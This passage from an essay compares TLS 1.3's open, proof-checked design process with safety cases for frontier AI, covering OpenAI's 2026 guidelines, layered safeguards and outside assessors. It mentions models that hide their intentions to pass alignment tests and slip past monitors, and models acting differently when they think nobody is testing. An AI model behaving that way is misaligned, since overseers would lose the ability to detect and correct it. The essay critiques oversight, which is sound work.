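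### A standard that people attacked before release

TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol behind secure websites, is probably the best example of culture and proof working together. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes it and lets anyone join its mailing lists, read its drafts and object to them.

With earlier versions of TLS, engineers repeatedly released a version, researchers found ways to attack it, and engineers repaired it while many computers still ran the flawed one. When the IETF began work on version 1.3 in 2014, the group in charge encouraged researchers to analyse the drafts before release. The group went through 28 drafts before publishing the standard in August 2018.

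The group had to decide what the protocol was for, which was partly a matter of values. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, the IETF had declared that pervasive monitoring was an attack that its protocols should resist. TLS 1.3 dropped an old key exchange that let anyone who stole a server's private key read traffic recorded years before. Some banks and other companies wanted to keep a way of decrypting traffic inside their own networks. The group debated their proposals but didn't adopt them. A proof couldn't have settled that dispute, because a protocol that allowed this decryption could still have met its specification.

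In 2016 Cas Cremers and three colleagues published an analysis of the tenth draft using Tamarin, which searches for attacks much as ProVerif does. They proved several of the draft's intended properties. They then added a feature the group was considering, which would let a server ask a user to prove her identity partway through a connection, and Tamarin found an attack on it.

Suppose Alice connects to a website run by Mallory, who is separately connected to Alice's bank. Both connections then break off, and as they resume, Mallory copies the random numbers and labels from one to the other, so their records look alike even though their keys differ. When the bank asks Mallory to prove who he is, he passes the request to Alice. She signs it, thinking she is identifying herself to his site. He sends her signature to the bank, which now believes he is Alice.

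The attack worked because Alice's signature covered too little of the connection to show which server she meant it for. The researchers reported this to the group, which changed the design so that the signature covered more. The flaw never reached the published standard, so nobody had to repair web browsers.

Other teams analysed later drafts using several methods. Broadly, they proved that an attacker who controls the whole network can't read the messages or impersonate a server, as long as the underlying cryptography is sound and the honest participants keep their keys secret. These proofs mainly covered the design, so people who write the software still have to follow it, generate unpredictable random numbers and avoid memory errors like Heartbleed.

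The standard also leaves some decisions to application designers. Someone returning to a website can send data before the new connection is fully set up, but an attacker may be able to record that data and send it again. Repeating a request to load a news page does no harm, but repeating a request to pay £100 could charge the user twice. The standard warns of this and forbids applications from using the feature until someone has defined when it is safe.

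Ordinary testing found a problem that a proof about secrecy wouldn't cover. Some older network equipment, such as office firewalls, blocked TLS 1.3 connections because it didn't recognise them. The designers made the protocol look more like the previous version so that the equipment would let it through.

Earlier proofs also had a gap, because they did not cover one device both starting and answering a connection with the same key. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described the "Selfie" attack, which works when two devices share a secret key in advance and either can start a connection. An attacker sends a device's own messages back to it, and the device connects to itself but identifies the other end as its partner. The IETF later published guidance on using such keys safely. The people involved had kept looking for faults after they had their proofs, which nobody did with the Nimrod.

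### Safety cases for AI

Safety cases are a natural compromise for AI because a developer can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement in a single argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Such an argument is only as strong as its weakest necessary step, and the steps in a safety case for an advanced AI would have very different kinds of support.

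| Claim in the safety case | Best support available | What a reader still has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| The core of the sandbox keeps programs apart | A proof, like the one for seL4 | The hardware works, and the software around the core leaves no other way out |
| Training pauses if nobody answers an urgent alert in time | A proof about a small piece of software | The monitor raises the alert, and the time limit is short enough |
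| The monitor notices misbehaviour | Tests using known kinds of misbehaviour | New kinds will resemble the known ones |
| The model does not try to deceive its developers | Tests, and study of its training and inner workings | The model behaves the same way when it doesn't think anyone is testing it |
| The list of dangers is complete | Experts who try to add to it | The experts have thought of everything important |
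| The developer reported all its results and will stop if the argument fails | Outside inspection | The inspectors saw enough, or the developer is honest |

The claims engineers could prove are mostly about the software around the model. Claims about the model itself have to rest on tests, and the last two depend largely on the developer's culture. A proof that the sandbox is secure would be valuable after the events of July 2026, but it wouldn't show that the model is safe to release.

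On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a developer trains its most advanced models by rewarding what they do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

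Several of OpenAI's guidelines address the failures that Haddon-Cave described. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a second person must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team must respond. The senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect. A dissenter who read the Nimrod reports would almost certainly have noticed that 40% of the hazards were still open.

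An employee who disagrees may still not say so, and all three people with a veto are senior managers who have to consider competitors. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it restarted its most advanced training three days later. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage of a model's development, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

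OpenAI says there that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it combines several layers of protection. If three layers each miss one dangerous action in ten and fail independently, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But they may not fail independently, because a model that has learned to hide its intentions could pass the alignment tests and also give the monitor nothing suspicious to read. If every action that gets past one layer also gets past the others, the three together still miss one in ten. Anyone making a safety case therefore has to argue that the layers fail for different reasons, which is much harder to test than each layer by itself.

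In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them fully, but he doesn't think they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that a very capable system might do something that isn't on a list of dangers. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That last change seems clearly right, because the company can learn about the model from a blocked attempt, and the next attempt may not be blocked.

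### Who gets to look?

Researchers could attack TLS 1.3 because the IETF published every draft. An AI developer has good reasons not to publish its model's parameters or the details of its security, so outsiders have to rely on the people it gives access to.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. It said their work would complement its safety cases. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. One assessor, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Another, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests and see some of the documents behind its safety cases. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

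These assessors are likely to do better than QinetiQ, which could have read the Nimrod reports but didn't. Their difficulty is getting access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee, but these are short pilot projects that limit what the assessors can see and whom they can speak to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may be resentful, but they had worked closely on an earlier outside investigation and know how such negotiations go.

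According to Zvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The last row of the table therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's word. An assessor could find the alignment tests excellent and still not know whether a manager had overruled the results.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the figures it has published, because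 they come from its internal code. Under this rule, a company whose figures understated its models' abilities could cross the agreed level without having to demonstrate its safeguards.
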